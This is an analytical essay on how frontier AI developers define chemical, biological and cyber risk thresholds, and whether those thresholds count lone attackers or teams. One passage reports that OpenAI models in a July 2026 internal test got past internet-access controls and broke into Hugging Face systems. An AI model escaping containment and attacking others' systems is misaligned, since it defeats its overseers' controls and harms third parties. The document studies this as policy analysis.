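The August report also contains a rough estimate of the danger, which depends on the number of attackers and not on how many people each one has. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic puts the chance that a given threat actor makes an attempt at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying these figures gives a range of 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 500. The overall range he reports, 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, is ten times higher at both ends. That would fit about ten threat actors, although Mowshowitz reports no number and asks how many there are. He finds the chance of an attempt too low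 if the actors include large nations, and points out that the chance of success should depend on how much the AI helps.

### How Anthropic judged its 2026 models

Anthropic based its verdict on Opus 4.8 partly on a comparison with Claude Mythos Preview, which it had assessed in April, and reported that Opus 4.8 was weaker overall. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* disputes the inference that the earlier verdict also holds for Opus 4.8, because that would require Opus 4.8 to be no better than Mythos Preview on every relevant ability. Opus 4.8 did better on two chemical and biological tests, though Anthropic discounted those results. Anthropic had also assessed Mythos Preview before rewriting the threshold, so the earlier verdict applied to a different version of it.

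Anthropic's closest verdict came in June, when it judged that Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 but accepted that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced actors. Under the February wording, accepting this would nearly have meant conceding that the model had crossed the threshold, although the weapon would also have had to threaten damage far beyond COVID-19's. Anthropic rewrote the threshold in May, which may have decided the result. Mowshowitz thinks the evidence pointed to a good deal of uplift, and that Anthropic moved the goalposts by stressing the model's weakness in generating ideas and in strategic judgement.

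Anthropic used the same kind of evidence for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public record, agrees that the model probably does not cross CB-2. It reports that the case rests mostly on human testers, who found that the model fell short in strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. But it estimates that fewer than ten experts may have taken part, with only three judging chemical weapons. It also questions an automated test that gave people two to three hours to design RNA sequences and gave the model a fixed budget of about $50 worth of text. MCNAIR estimates that the people had two to ten times the resources, so the test may have understated what the model can do.

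A team would want strategic judgement and original ideas from a senior colleague, so these tests fit the definition fairly well. But the threshold concerns what the team can do with the model, which the tests don't measure. Four good PhDs might supply some of the judgement the model lacks by discarding its bad suggestions and following up the good ones. If so, a model that experts rate as a poor substitute for themselves could still be enough for the team to finish. However, recent PhDs might not be able to tell which suggestions are bad, in which case even a model that experts rate highly might not be enough. Only a trial with teams could settle this.

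Mowshowitz raises a related objection to Anthropic's view that harmful help takes sustained use over many sessions. He argues that an attacker may have a single bottleneck, and that one conversation might be enough to remove it. Anthropic's definition strengthens this objection, because the team it describes lacks only a top specialist.

There has been little outside scrutiny. MCNAIR found no sign that Anthropic had asked third parties to check its chemical and biological findings for Mythos 5.1, although the company had given outsiders an early version of the model to assess other risks. MCNAIR cites the biosecurity organization SecureBio's review of an earlier Anthropic Risk Report as an example to follow. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic, has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report. According to Mowshowitz, it did not request one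 for the August report.

According to *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a post on LessWrong, Anthropic added protections against misuse of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in response to both thresholds, though it judged that the models had crossed only the lower one. The post proposes warning levels between the two thresholds, based on how far a model reduces particular bottlenecks. These levels could register a model that can do half of a specialist's work, or that can replace one specialist for a team that lacks two.

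Crossing CB-2 would matter more for model theft. For models over the threshold, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security roughly equal to the fourth of five levels defined by the research organization RAND. Anthropic itself plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, apply them to more kinds of use, and identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and share them with policymakers. Mowshowitz objects that ASL-3 security treats nation-states as out of scope. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active offensive programs. Anthropic removed state programs from the wording of this threshold in February but still counts them among the actors it worries about.

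## OpenAI's thresholds for novices, for experts and for AI working without people

OpenAI's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons describe a novice, an expert, and an AI system that can do the work without people, but not a team. The company's cybersecurity thresholds don't describe an attacker.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) sets two levels in each area it tracks. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates an unprecedented kind of threat, and OpenAI needs safeguards even while developing it. "Severe harm" means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

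This wording still seems to be current, although OpenAI is working on a replacement. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it would "evolve" the framework. In late October, Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) still used the April 2025 definition of Critical. OpenAI published a statement on its safeguards on 18 November, but a detailed Japanese news report on it, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), mentions no new thresholds.

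### Novices and known weapons

A model reaches the High threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it gives "novice" actors meaningful help that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", and measures the help against unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

The most natural reading of "actors" and "anyone" is that OpenAI has in mind many separate people, each counted as one actor. In security work a single actor can be a whole gang, but a technical background belongs to a person. This reading also explains why OpenAI uses both the plural "actors" and the singular "anyone", and it fits OpenAI's general explanation of its thresholds, which describe things a model might "help someone do" or do on its own.

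It is less clear whether the threshold covers three novices working together. Each of them fits the definition, and a model that lets the three succeed has enabled novice actors to make a weapon, so the wording could include them. But it doesn't require OpenAI to check whether novices could succeed as a group. If a model helped three biology students succeed together but none of them succeed alone, OpenAI could place it below High without contradicting its own text. Anthropic's equivalent threshold does mention groups.

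The definition works badly for mixed teams. A biology student and an accountant together know less biology than two biology students, but the accountant doesn't count as a novice because OpenAI's definition requires a relevant background. A team of novices that recruits someone with a doctorate also falls outside the definition, and probably outside Anthropic's.

OpenAI describes the danger behind its High threshold more broadly than the threshold itself. It fears more frequent biological or chemical terrorism by "non-state actors", a term that could cover a lone student or an armed organization with hundreds of members. A model that helped a cell of twenty people make a known weapon would create the danger OpenAI describes, but whether the model had reached High would depend on the members' education.

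OpenAI's framework takes the attacker's identity into account in one place, the test for which categories of danger to track. The harm must be "net new", meaning that existing tools could not bring it about "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". Suppose ten trained people could have made a certain weapon with the tools of 2021 but one person could not. If a model now lets one person make it, the harm is net new. This is a good reason to consider the number of attackers. However, OpenAI doesn't tell evaluators how many attackers to assume when they decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

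### What OpenAI changed after 2023

The first version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), had four risk levels. At the lowest, a model gave no more help than a textbook or search engine. The table compares the other three with the two levels in the 2025 version.

| Version and level | Whom the model helps | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, Medium | Existing experts | A known weapon, with better help than before |
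| 2023, High | An expert | A novel threat |
| 2023, High (alternative) | Anyone with basic training in a relevant field | A known weapon |
| 2023, Critical | An expert | A highly dangerous novel threat |
| 2023, Critical (alternative) | Anyone | A known weapon |
| 2023, Critical (alternative) | Nobody has to do the work | The full cycle of making a regulated or novel weapon |
| 2025, High | "Novice" actors | A known biological or chemical weapon |
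| 2025, Critical | An expert | A highly dangerous novel threat |
| 2025, Critical (alternative) | Nobody has to do the work | The full cycle of making a regulated or novel biological weapon |

In its 2023 beta framework, OpenAI explained its levels partly by accessibility, meaning how many people in the world could make a weapon. Experts were a small pool, people who had taken something like an introductory undergraduate biology course were a much larger one, and helping "anyone" would "maximally extend accessibility". The pool grew from level to level, but the wording never described more than one person at work. The framework therefore did not distinguish a million people who could each build a weapon alone from a million who could do it only in teams of five.

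The beta version of OpenAI's framework rated a model Critical if it let anyone, even an untrained person, make a known weapon, and OpenAI promised not to develop such a model further unless it could reduce the risk. Version 2, from 2025, rates the same model High, so OpenAI can continue development but needs tighter security while it does so and safeguards before release.

OpenAI also dropped the level for experts who want to make known weapons. In 2023 it considered this risk limited because experts already have the knowledge and have reputations to lose. The reputation argument is more convincing for a university professor than for a specialist who has already joined a violent group. Version 2 has no biological threshold for a model that helps a team of trained people make a known weapon faster or with fewer members.

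### What share of novices

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary published after the 2025 update, points out that the High threshold doesn't specify whether a model must enable 0.01% or 100% of novices. If a million people have the necessary background, that could mean anywhere from a hundred people to all million.

OpenAI presumably means something between one novice succeeding with the model's help and every novice succeeding, but that range is very wide. Neither extreme would work as a test. If one novice in 10,000 could succeed, a trial as large as the one with 527 red teams would have only about a 5% chance of including such a person, and evaluators would need about 30,000 participants for a 95% chance. If every novice had to succeed, a single careless participant would be enough to keep the model below the threshold.

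A single successful attack could kill thousands of people, which already meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm, and this is a reason to choose a low figure. The danger OpenAI describes also includes the frequency of attacks, which depends on how many novices a model enables and how many of them want to do harm. Even a small share of a very large population could produce several new attackers.

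The commentary treats biological and cyber misuse as relatively low-stakes, at least when a company hosts the model and can withdraw it, because small-scale misuse will probably be noticed before large-scale misuse happens. That would justify tolerating a higher share. The argument is fairly good for chemical weapons and most cyberattacks, but weaker for a disease that spreads between people, because the first misuse might already be large-scale.

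OpenAI would face the same question for teams, and the answer would also depend on how the teams form. Suppose a project has two hard stages. With the model's help, one novice in ten can do each stage, and the two abilities are unrelated. Only 1% of novices can do both alone. If evaluators pair novices at random, about 3.6% of pairs can do both stages between them. But if a novice who can do the first stage deliberately finds a partner who can do the second, the pair always succeeds.

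The same model therefore enables 1% of novices, 3.6% of random pairs and all pairs formed for this purpose. Real attackers would try to choose partners with the skills they lack, but secrecy makes such partners hard to find. If OpenAI set the required share of novices at, say, 2%, it would still have to decide whether to count people or pairs, because this model would be below the threshold for people and above it for pairs.

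The commentary raises a similar problem with one kind of evidence that OpenAI accepts for its safeguards, how often users got around the safeguards of past models. It argues that this is weak evidence against one sophisticated team that keeps trying until it gets through. The evidence would make more sense if OpenAI worried only about a hundred teams misusing a model and could accept a few successes, but OpenAI's framework does not settle which threat it means. The commentary suggests that OpenAI list the actors it plans to withstand and those it does not, as Anthropic did.

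### An expert, or no people at all

A model reaches the Critical threshold for biological and chemical weapons if it can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", such as one comparable to a new agent in the US government's most dangerous class. A threat vector here is a way of causing harm.

OpenAI's Critical threshold refers to "an expert", which is one person, so it covers the lone specialist whom Anthropic's CB-2 leaves out. A model would reach the threshold if it did the work of the assistants and colleagues that such a specialist lacks, and the specialist then succeeded.

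A model could also cross Anthropic's CB-2 threshold without reaching OpenAI's Critical threshold. It would cross CB-2 if it supplied the knowledge missing from the well-funded team of recent PhDs that Anthropic describes. Whether it reached Critical would depend on whether a recent PhD counts as an expert, which OpenAI's threshold doesn't specify, and whether one team member could have succeeded with the model's help but without the others. A strict reader could conclude that a model which helps five experts together, but no expert alone, has not enabled "an expert" to succeed.

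This reading is probably too strict. OpenAI does not write that the expert must work alone, and hardly anybody develops anything new in biology without help. If a model enabled an expert who directs a laboratory of thirty people to make a new pathogen, most readers would call the model's capability Critical, even though the laboratory did much of the work. The singular may therefore refer to the person who uses the model and leave open how many people work under them. But then the same threshold covers a lone scientist and a whole institute, which have very different baselines, and OpenAI doesn't state a baseline for the Critical level.

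A model can also reach Critical without helping an expert, if someone can connect it to tools and equipment and it can then complete the full cycle of making a regulated or novel biological weapon "without human intervention". The beta also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI writes in a footnote to version 2 that it prioritizes testing for biological threats because they could be more severe.

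"Without human intervention" limits the number of people who do the work to close to zero, but not the number who want the weapon. Somebody still has to buy the equipment, connect the model and tell it what to make, and that could be a rich heir or a ministry. Such an attacker can largely use money in place of colleagues.

Read literally, the condition is very hard to meet. If a model could do everything except refill a machine once a day, and an untrained helper did that, the model would have replaced an entire team of scientists, but a human would still have intervened. The model would almost certainly be High, because a novice could be the helper, but it would be Critical only if it could also enable an expert to develop something new. A threshold that requires no people therefore does not capture a reduction from ten people to one, which matters more to a lone actor than a reduction from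 one to none.

### Cyber thresholds that describe the work

A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". OpenAI's two examples are a model that automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets and a model that automates the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice.

The definition doesn't specify who is attacking. One advantage is that OpenAI doesn't have to decide whether three people count as a group or whether their backgrounds are basic. The definition also suits a crime that is often limited by skilled labour. If a gang can run only as many attacks as its few skilled members have time for, a model that does their work lets the gang run more attacks without recruiting.

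*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the threshold requires automation, although AI might greatly increase what human attackers can do before it automates anything. For example, a model might let one person do the work of four while that person still makes every decision. This danger is real, but the threshold doesn't strictly require automation. OpenAI writes "including by automating", so other ways of removing a bottleneck could also count. It is less clear whether a fourfold gain in productivity removes a bottleneck or only eases it.

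The beta addressed this case directly by rating a model Medium in cybersecurity if it made operators more productive by some set amount on important tasks. OpenAI's example was saving more than half of their time. It reasoned that attackers could mount more or better attacks if a model could replace a skilled professional or speed one up. A model that halves the time each task takes lets two operators do the work of four, so this was close to a threshold for headcount. It was also a low threshold, since OpenAI allowed itself to release Medium models and many ordinary coding assistants might have qualified. Version 2 has no equivalent in cybersecurity, although OpenAI uses an imagined human assistant to define its separate threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

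A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find previously unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-defended, important real systems and build working attacks on them "without human intervention". The second is that it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish against a well-defended target, "given only a high level desired goal". The second condition still involves one person, who supplies the goal.

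OpenAI explains that such a model could lead to "catastrophe from unilateral actors". "Unilateral" means acting without anybody else's agreement, so the term covers governments as well as individuals. It still suggests a concern about people acting alone, because they have no accomplices who might refuse or inform the police.

### GPT-6 Astra and "without a person guiding each step"

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. The commentary on the 2025 framework had described this threshold as extremely high, but the model reached it less than seventeen months after OpenAI adopted it.

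In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI bases this decision on whether the model, given suitable tools, can discover new flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and turn them into attacks "without a person guiding each step". It then repeats the formal condition, "without human intervention". If a person chooses the target, checks the model's progress every evening and sends it back when it gets stuck, nobody is guiding each step, but a human has intervened. The looser phrase therefore covers a model supervised by one operator, which the formal condition excludes.

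The published evidence doesn't show which of these OpenAI observed. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. On a newer internal test with 20 recent flaws, it also found and exploited two unknown ones. In expert-led assessments, it found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and a well-defended operating system and combined them into complete attacks. OpenAI doesn't say in the announcement how many experts took part or how often they stepped in. It also doesn't estimate how many people and weeks the same work would have taken without the model, which would be the most useful figure for judging headcount.

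The judgement also depends on the word "many", since a browser and an operating system are two systems, although very widely used ones. Later evidence is broader. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*, OpenAI reported that its researchers used a specialized model to find 81 serious unknown flaws in Firefox, and that the model helped to develop working attacks on 948 flaws in Linux, 588 of them previously unknown. These figures show how much the model can do when researchers use it, but not that it could have done the same without them.

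Astra might not have been Critical under the 2023 wording. The beta required a model to find such flaws "across all software projects", and evidence about a browser and an operating system could not establish that. OpenAI's reported findings on Astra are closer to the beta's High level, which covered valuable attacks on well-defended targets without human intervention. On this condition, at least, OpenAI's 2025 change made Critical easier to reach and brought it closer to something a company can test.

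Cost also matters once a model needs little supervision, because an attacker is then limited by how many copies of it they can run. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI also rates GPT-6.1 Terra, which costs a tenth as much as Astra for the same amount of text, as Critical in cybersecurity. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI once set 10,000 agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks by themselves) to work on one mathematical problem. OpenAI has its own computers, but an attacker with money and no collaborators could run a small fraction of that number if the safeguards allowed it.

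An attack can also happen without a human attacker. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says Astra was not involved, but it now plans for two dangers from models with such abilities: malicious users, and models that take harmful actions nobody asked for. OpenAI's cyber thresholds cover both because they describe what the model can do without specifying who directs it, while a threshold that begins with "individuals or groups" or "novice actors" covers only the first.

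### Teams and the safeguards for Critical models

The size of the attacking team also affects how well OpenAI can prevent misuse. In a set of tests that tried to trick models into giving disallowed help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has other filters behind these refusals, but attackers who can make many attempts are more likely to get a request through.

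OpenAI also refuses more kinds of request from accounts that it considers higher risk, and examines more of their activity at once. This works best against a lone actor with one account, and less well against a team that divides its questions or a person with several accounts. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's November statement describes investigations after release that combine information from several accounts. That is the right kind of defence against a small team, but the newspaper doesn't report how often OpenAI manages to link related accounts.

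The next version of the framework may or may not describe teams. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, traces the rewrite to that breach and to Astra's abilities, both of which concern what models might do by themselves. OpenAI wants the new version to bring together its monitoring, alignment and security measures across training and release, which it could do without changing the phrase "novice actors".

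## Google DeepMind's "low to medium resourced actors"

Google DeepMind describes the attacker in its weapons threshold by resources instead of education. A model reaches this threshold, CBRN uplift level 1, if it gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios" and this leads to additional expected harm "at severe scale". The wording comes from version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework*, last updated on 17 April 2026. In July the company's *Frontier Safety* page listed no later version, and its October report on Gemini 4 Argon uses the same levels.

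Version 3.1 was the first to include a glossary. The three-page glossary distinguishes four kinds of deployment but has no entry for "actor", "resourced" or "reference scenarios". It uses "actor" in a note on how security measures differ "for each category of actor", but does not explain the word.

### From a non-expert to a class of actors

The attacker in the weapons threshold has changed twice since the first version.

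| Version | Whom the model helps | What the help leads to |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | A non-expert | Known biological threats |
| 1.0 (second threshold) | An expert with a doctorate or more | Novel biological threats |
| 2.0 (February 2025) | A low-resourced actor | A much greater ability to cause mass casualties |
| 3.0 (September 2025) | Low to medium resourced actors | Additional expected harm at severe scale, in reference scenarios |
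| 3.1 (April 2026) | Low to medium resourced actors | The same as in 3.0 |
| 3.1 (tracked level) | Low to medium resourced actors | A material risk of attacks that do significant but not severe harm |

Version 1.0 closely resembled OpenAI's framework, with one threshold for beginners and known threats and another for experts and new threats. It was also narrower than the later versions. Its entry in AGORA, a database of AI policies, lists biosecurity among its subjects but doesn't mention chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons (*Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, 2024).

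A "non-expert" can only be a person, so version 1.0 described somebody working alone, or at least did not mention helpers. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind merged the two thresholds, extended them to all CBRN weapons and described the attacker by resources instead of skill. It kept the singular, but an "actor" can be a group, so the threshold could cover groups from February 2025 onwards. The later change to "actors" therefore made less difference. The plural may only mean that many such attackers exist, as it probably does in OpenAI's "novice actors".

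Version 3.0 added the word "medium", which matters more for headcount because money can pay for staff. Google DeepMind (2025) said at the time that it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. That explains the stricter description of the harm, but not why the company now includes better-funded actors.

The switch to "expected harm" removes one ambiguity found in Anthropic's threshold. Expected harm is the harm an attack would do multiplied by its probability, so a developer can add up the contributions of lone attackers and groups of different sizes without deciding whether a model must help individuals, groups or both. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people would attempt an attack alone, and a model raises each one's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, adding 0.9 expected successes. Suppose 50 groups of five would also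 try, and the model raises each group's chance from 1 in 100 to 1 in 20, adding another 2. If each success did the same harm, an evaluator who considered only lone actors would miss more than two thirds of the increase.

Google DeepMind may not add up harm across attackers this way. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes estimating the harm that could follow when "a relevant threat actor" receives help in a given scenario, which seems to mean one attacker at a time. The report also calls these estimates highly uncertain because there is so little historical data.

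### Resources as a stand-in for headcount

Google DeepMind's threshold describes attackers by their resources, so it covers some low-resourced attackers who fall outside both of Anthropic's thresholds, such as a lone specialist on an ordinary salary or four graduates who have a friend with a doctorate. Evaluators also don't have to decide how many experts a "basic" group may contain.

An actor's resources are a poor guide to how many people it has, however. A classification based on money would put a retired engineer with $200,000 in savings together with a group of twenty people who can each contribute $10,000. But the group can do twenty times as much work in a year and is far more likely to include someone with the skill the project needs.

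They might fall into different classes if "resourced" includes labour. At $5,000 a month, the group's year of work would be worth $1.2 million and the engineer's $60,000. Organizations often count staff among their resources, but nothing in version 3.1 supports or excludes this reading. It is also unclear whether equipment counts. Zhang's radicalized graduate researcher has less than $1,000 but can use a university laboratory that may have cost millions.

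A group's money limits its size reasonably well when it has to pay everyone, but a violent sect can have 200 members who work for free. Resources are therefore least useful for estimating the size of groups held together by belief, which are among the groups a developer has most reason to worry about.

The boundary between "medium" and "well-resourced" is also unclear. Elsewhere in version 3.1, Google DeepMind calls state attackers and some non-state ones "well-resourced", so "medium" presumably refers to attackers with fewer resources. Anthropic's example of a well-resourced team has millions of dollars. If Google DeepMind uses the term in the same way, a medium-resourced attacker might have several hundred thousand dollars, enough for a handful of paid staff, but the company hasn't given a figure.

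The baseline doesn't account for group size either. In a footnote, Google DeepMind writes that it measures the extra harm against a world without generative AI, but it doesn't mention that members of a group can help one another.

### The upper limit implied by the security rationale

The best evidence of these actors' size is Google DeepMind's explanation of how well companies should guard a model at this level against theft. Google DeepMind argues that the low to medium resourced actors who would gain most from CBRN help are unlikely to threaten the model's weights "at the level of OC3 groups". OC3 is the third of RAND's five classes of attacker and includes criminal syndicates and malicious insiders. These actors are therefore weaker than a criminal syndicate, which suggests a lone person or a modest group.

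That conclusion is tentative because the comparison concerns the ability to steal a model, not to build a weapon. Thirty chemists with no hacking skills could be unable to steal a model from Google and still form a large, capable weapons team. Google DeepMind also limits the claim to the actors "who would be likely to experience the most CBRN uplift". A medium-resourced group that gains less, perhaps because it already has a broad range of skills, might pose a greater risk of theft.

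An insider would also undermine the argument, since access to a model doesn't depend on money. A poor group with one member employed at Google might have a better chance of stealing the weights than a rich group with none. Google DeepMind partly addressed this in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. Version 3.0 (2025) had recommended the second of RAND's five security levels. Version 3.1 recommends "Security Level 2+", which adds measures such as background checks and exercises that imitate sophisticated attackers, to protect against insiders and "well-resourced non-state external actors".

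Google DeepMind's explanation for the recommendation hardly changed, although it fits the old level better. If the people who want the weapon can't steal the model, defending against more capable thieves matters less, and the second level might be enough. The higher standard makes more sense if the thief and the weapon-maker can be different people. For example, a syndicate could steal a model for profit and then publish it, making it available to every lone actor. Google DeepMind mentions the danger of a leak in the same explanation, so it has probably considered this, but its argument about OC3 groups covers only attackers who steal the model for their own use.

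### The same attacker at a lower level of harm

In version 3.1 of its framework, Google DeepMind introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which sit below the main thresholds and cover risks that are significant but not severe. The tracked level for CBRN weapons has the same attackers and reference scenarios as the main threshold and differs only in the harm. A model at the tracked level needs an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards. At the main threshold it also needs a safety case, a structured argument that the company has reduced the risk enough.

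*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a researcher at the AI policy research organization GovAI, welcomes the tracked levels because they let the company act before a risk becomes severe. It objects that Google DeepMind doesn't explain how significant harm differs from severe harm in practice. The post doesn't discuss the wording about actors, but that wording makes the objection more serious. Both levels describe the same attackers, so the undefined difference in harm is almost all that separates them.

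A smaller attack usually needs fewer people, so in practice the tracked level may concern lone actors more often than the main threshold does. But because both levels describe actors in the same words, they can miss a change that should matter. Suppose one model lets teams of five carry out an attack, and its successor lets one person carry out the same attack. The harm from each attack is the same and both attackers are low-resourced, but far more people could now attempt it, since none would need to find four accomplices. If each attack would do significant but not severe harm, both models might sit at the tracked level, unless Google DeepMind judged that the larger number of attackers made the total harm severe. Google DeepMind could instead have defined the levels by attacker, with the lower one for models that help small teams and the higher one for models that help a person alone.

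### Cyberattacks measured by cost

Google DeepMind's thresholds for cyber attacks and harmful manipulation don't describe an attacker. A model reaches the cyber threshold by giving "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. The manipulation threshold, which the company calls exploratory, concerns a model's ability to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

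In version 1.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind also defined one cyber threshold in terms of a person, covering models that let an amateur carry out sophisticated attacks. Another covered the automation of simpler attacks. Version 2.0 replaced the reference to an amateur with a cost test, which a model met if it cut the cost or resources needed for a high-impact attack by a factor of ten or more. If wages make up most of the cost, a tenfold cut is roughly the difference between ten people and one, so this was in effect a headcount threshold. Version 3.0 dropped the tenfold figure, and the current threshold requires only "sufficient" uplift.

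The company still measures cost when it tests models. For Gemini 3 Pro, it studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past fifteen years. One or two specialists estimated the cost of every phase of each attack, and the company then estimated how much of each phase AI could foreseeably automate. Such estimates can be converted into team sizes. If an attack took ten people six months and a model could do 80% of the work, twelve person-months would remain, which two people could finish in the original six months.

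The conversion has limits because Google DeepMind wants to know the average cost reduction a model offers. A gang of ten might save 80% of its costs, while a lone beginner who can't do one of the remaining tasks still fails. Even so, a cost estimate is more informative about team size than the phrase "low to medium resourced actors". A similar estimate for biological projects could show how many people's work a model replaces.

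### Reference scenarios

Google DeepMind's weapons threshold applies only "in reference scenarios", which are presumably written accounts of possible attacks that specify the attackers and their goals. If so, the scenarios, rather than the threshold, determine the size of the team.

The Gemini 3 Pro report gives some clues about these actors. Google DeepMind based its scenarios on public literature, case studies, expert surveys and its staff's judgement. It also wrote open-ended questions to cover "different threat actor profiles, resource levels, equipment used, and harm intended". The list separates profiles from resource levels and equipment, so a profile must contain something else, such as skill or the number of people. In another set of tests, experts worked through detailed scenarios and tried to extract information from the model that would help "specified actors". Google DeepMind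 has evidently described its attackers more fully than in the framework, but has not published the descriptions.

The hidden details could change whether a model reaches the threshold. For example, one scenario might involve a person with $50,000 and another a team of four sharing the same sum. A model that supplies one missing skill might be enough for the team but not for the lone actor, so it would stay below the threshold if Google DeepMind kept only the lone-actor scenario. If Google DeepMind later replaced the team with a lone actor, the threshold would become harder to cross without any change to the public framework. When Anthropic narrowed its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026, critics could at least compare the old text with the new.

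Google DeepMind has good reason to keep its scenarios secret, since a detailed one could serve as a plan. But an attacker would learn almost nothing from the number of people involved. Google DeepMind could publish that its scenarios involve, for example, one to five people with no more than a bachelor's degree, and keep everything else private.

An outside reviewer could also check the scenarios confidentially. The GovAI post criticizes version 3.1 for saying that external parties may take part "as needed" without specifying when, in what role or with what information. It also asks Google DeepMind to justify its choice of thresholds more fully. Without outside review or a fuller justification, outsiders must trust that the scenarios include small teams as well as lone actors.

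### How the Gemini safety reports apply the threshold

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which Google released in August 2025, was the first model to reach the company's alert threshold for CBRN weapons, an early warning that a model may be close to the main threshold. Google DeepMind at first couldn't rule out that the model had reached the main threshold too, but later concluded that it had not.

Version 2.0, which described a single low-resourced actor, was in force at the time. Gemini 3 Pro followed in November, after the change to version 3.0, and did not reach even the alert threshold. Yet it did better than Deep Think on one set of biology questions and about equally well on a test of virology laboratory problem-solving. Google DeepMind says the updated framework is "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". The change in rules probably accounts for much of the difference. Adding medium-resourced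 attackers should have made the threshold easier to reach, so the stricter description of the harm must have outweighed that change.

Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro generally fails to give instructions complete or new enough to "significantly enhance the capabilities of low to medium resourced threat actors". The help that testers found mostly saved time, and the company judged that this was not enough to cause additional harm at severe scale. But for a lone actor, saving a lot of time can partly make up for a lack of colleagues. The company still had some grounds for its conclusion, because the answers often lacked the detail needed to act on them, and reading faster doesn't give people skills they lack.

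The report describes the testers' expertise but doesn't say whether anyone tested a team. Experts ran the company's own scenario tests and compared the model's help with a short summary of what the internet alone would provide. Google DeepMind also considered early results from an outside laboratory trial of an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with novices. Panoplia Laboratories ran the trial, and the Frontier Model Forum partly funded it. The report doesn't say how many novices took part or whether they worked together.

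Other outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro might save time for technically trained users but was of little use to less trained ones, and sometimes worsened their performance. Both kinds of user could be low-resourced, so the threshold leaves unclear which result should count. In a mixed team, one trained member could use the model and pass the benefit on to the rest.

More detailed reporting of automated tests wouldn't answer the question about team size. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) selected three model reports whose documentation was among the most detailed, including Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compared them with a reporting standard called STREAM. But a benchmark tests only a model's answers, so a high score doesn't show whether one person or five could use them.

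Google DeepMind's latest assessment, of Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, is more worrying than earlier ones but no clearer about the attacker. Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes the summary of the company's 217-page safety report, which says the company "cannot rule out" that the model, without safeguards, is approaching the CBRN threshold for biological information. He complains that he often couldn't tell what the report's scores meant and that its table of thresholds was confusing. The word "approaching" adds to the uncertainty, because a model can approach a threshold without reaching it.

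The summary's finding on cyberattacks mentions "threat actors", although the formal threshold does not, but its finding on biological weapons leaves them out, although that threshold includes them. The summary describes the biological danger as "informational uplift with severe harm potential". A lone actor lacks more than information, since one person must still do all the physical work. A group with enough people and some laboratory experience might need only the information.

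## Other developers' wording, and where frameworks do count people

Other developers are no more exact about the number of attackers than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The table covers the chemical and biological weapons thresholds of four more companies, based on METR's December 2025 survey and, for Amazon, the Frontier Model Forum's May 2025 brief.

| Developer | Actor in the threshold | Number of people given |
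|---|---|---|
| Meta | Plural | No |
| Microsoft | Singular | No |
| Amazon | Singular | No |
| xAI | Absent | No |

Meta is the only one of the four that describes a team. In its least demanding scenarios, "small cells of low or moderate skill actors" become able to carry out complex laboratory work. In the others, the attacker is a well-resourced group of skilled people or a group with extensive resources. Meta doesn't say how many people make up a cell.

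A threshold written for a cell is easier to reach than the same threshold written for one person, because a cell may succeed where each member alone would fail. Amazon's threshold is more demanding in this respect, because the model must enable "a non-subject matter expert" to produce and deploy a weapon reliably. Meta's is more demanding in another way, because the model must "uniquely enable" a scenario, and one that only matched existing tools might not count.

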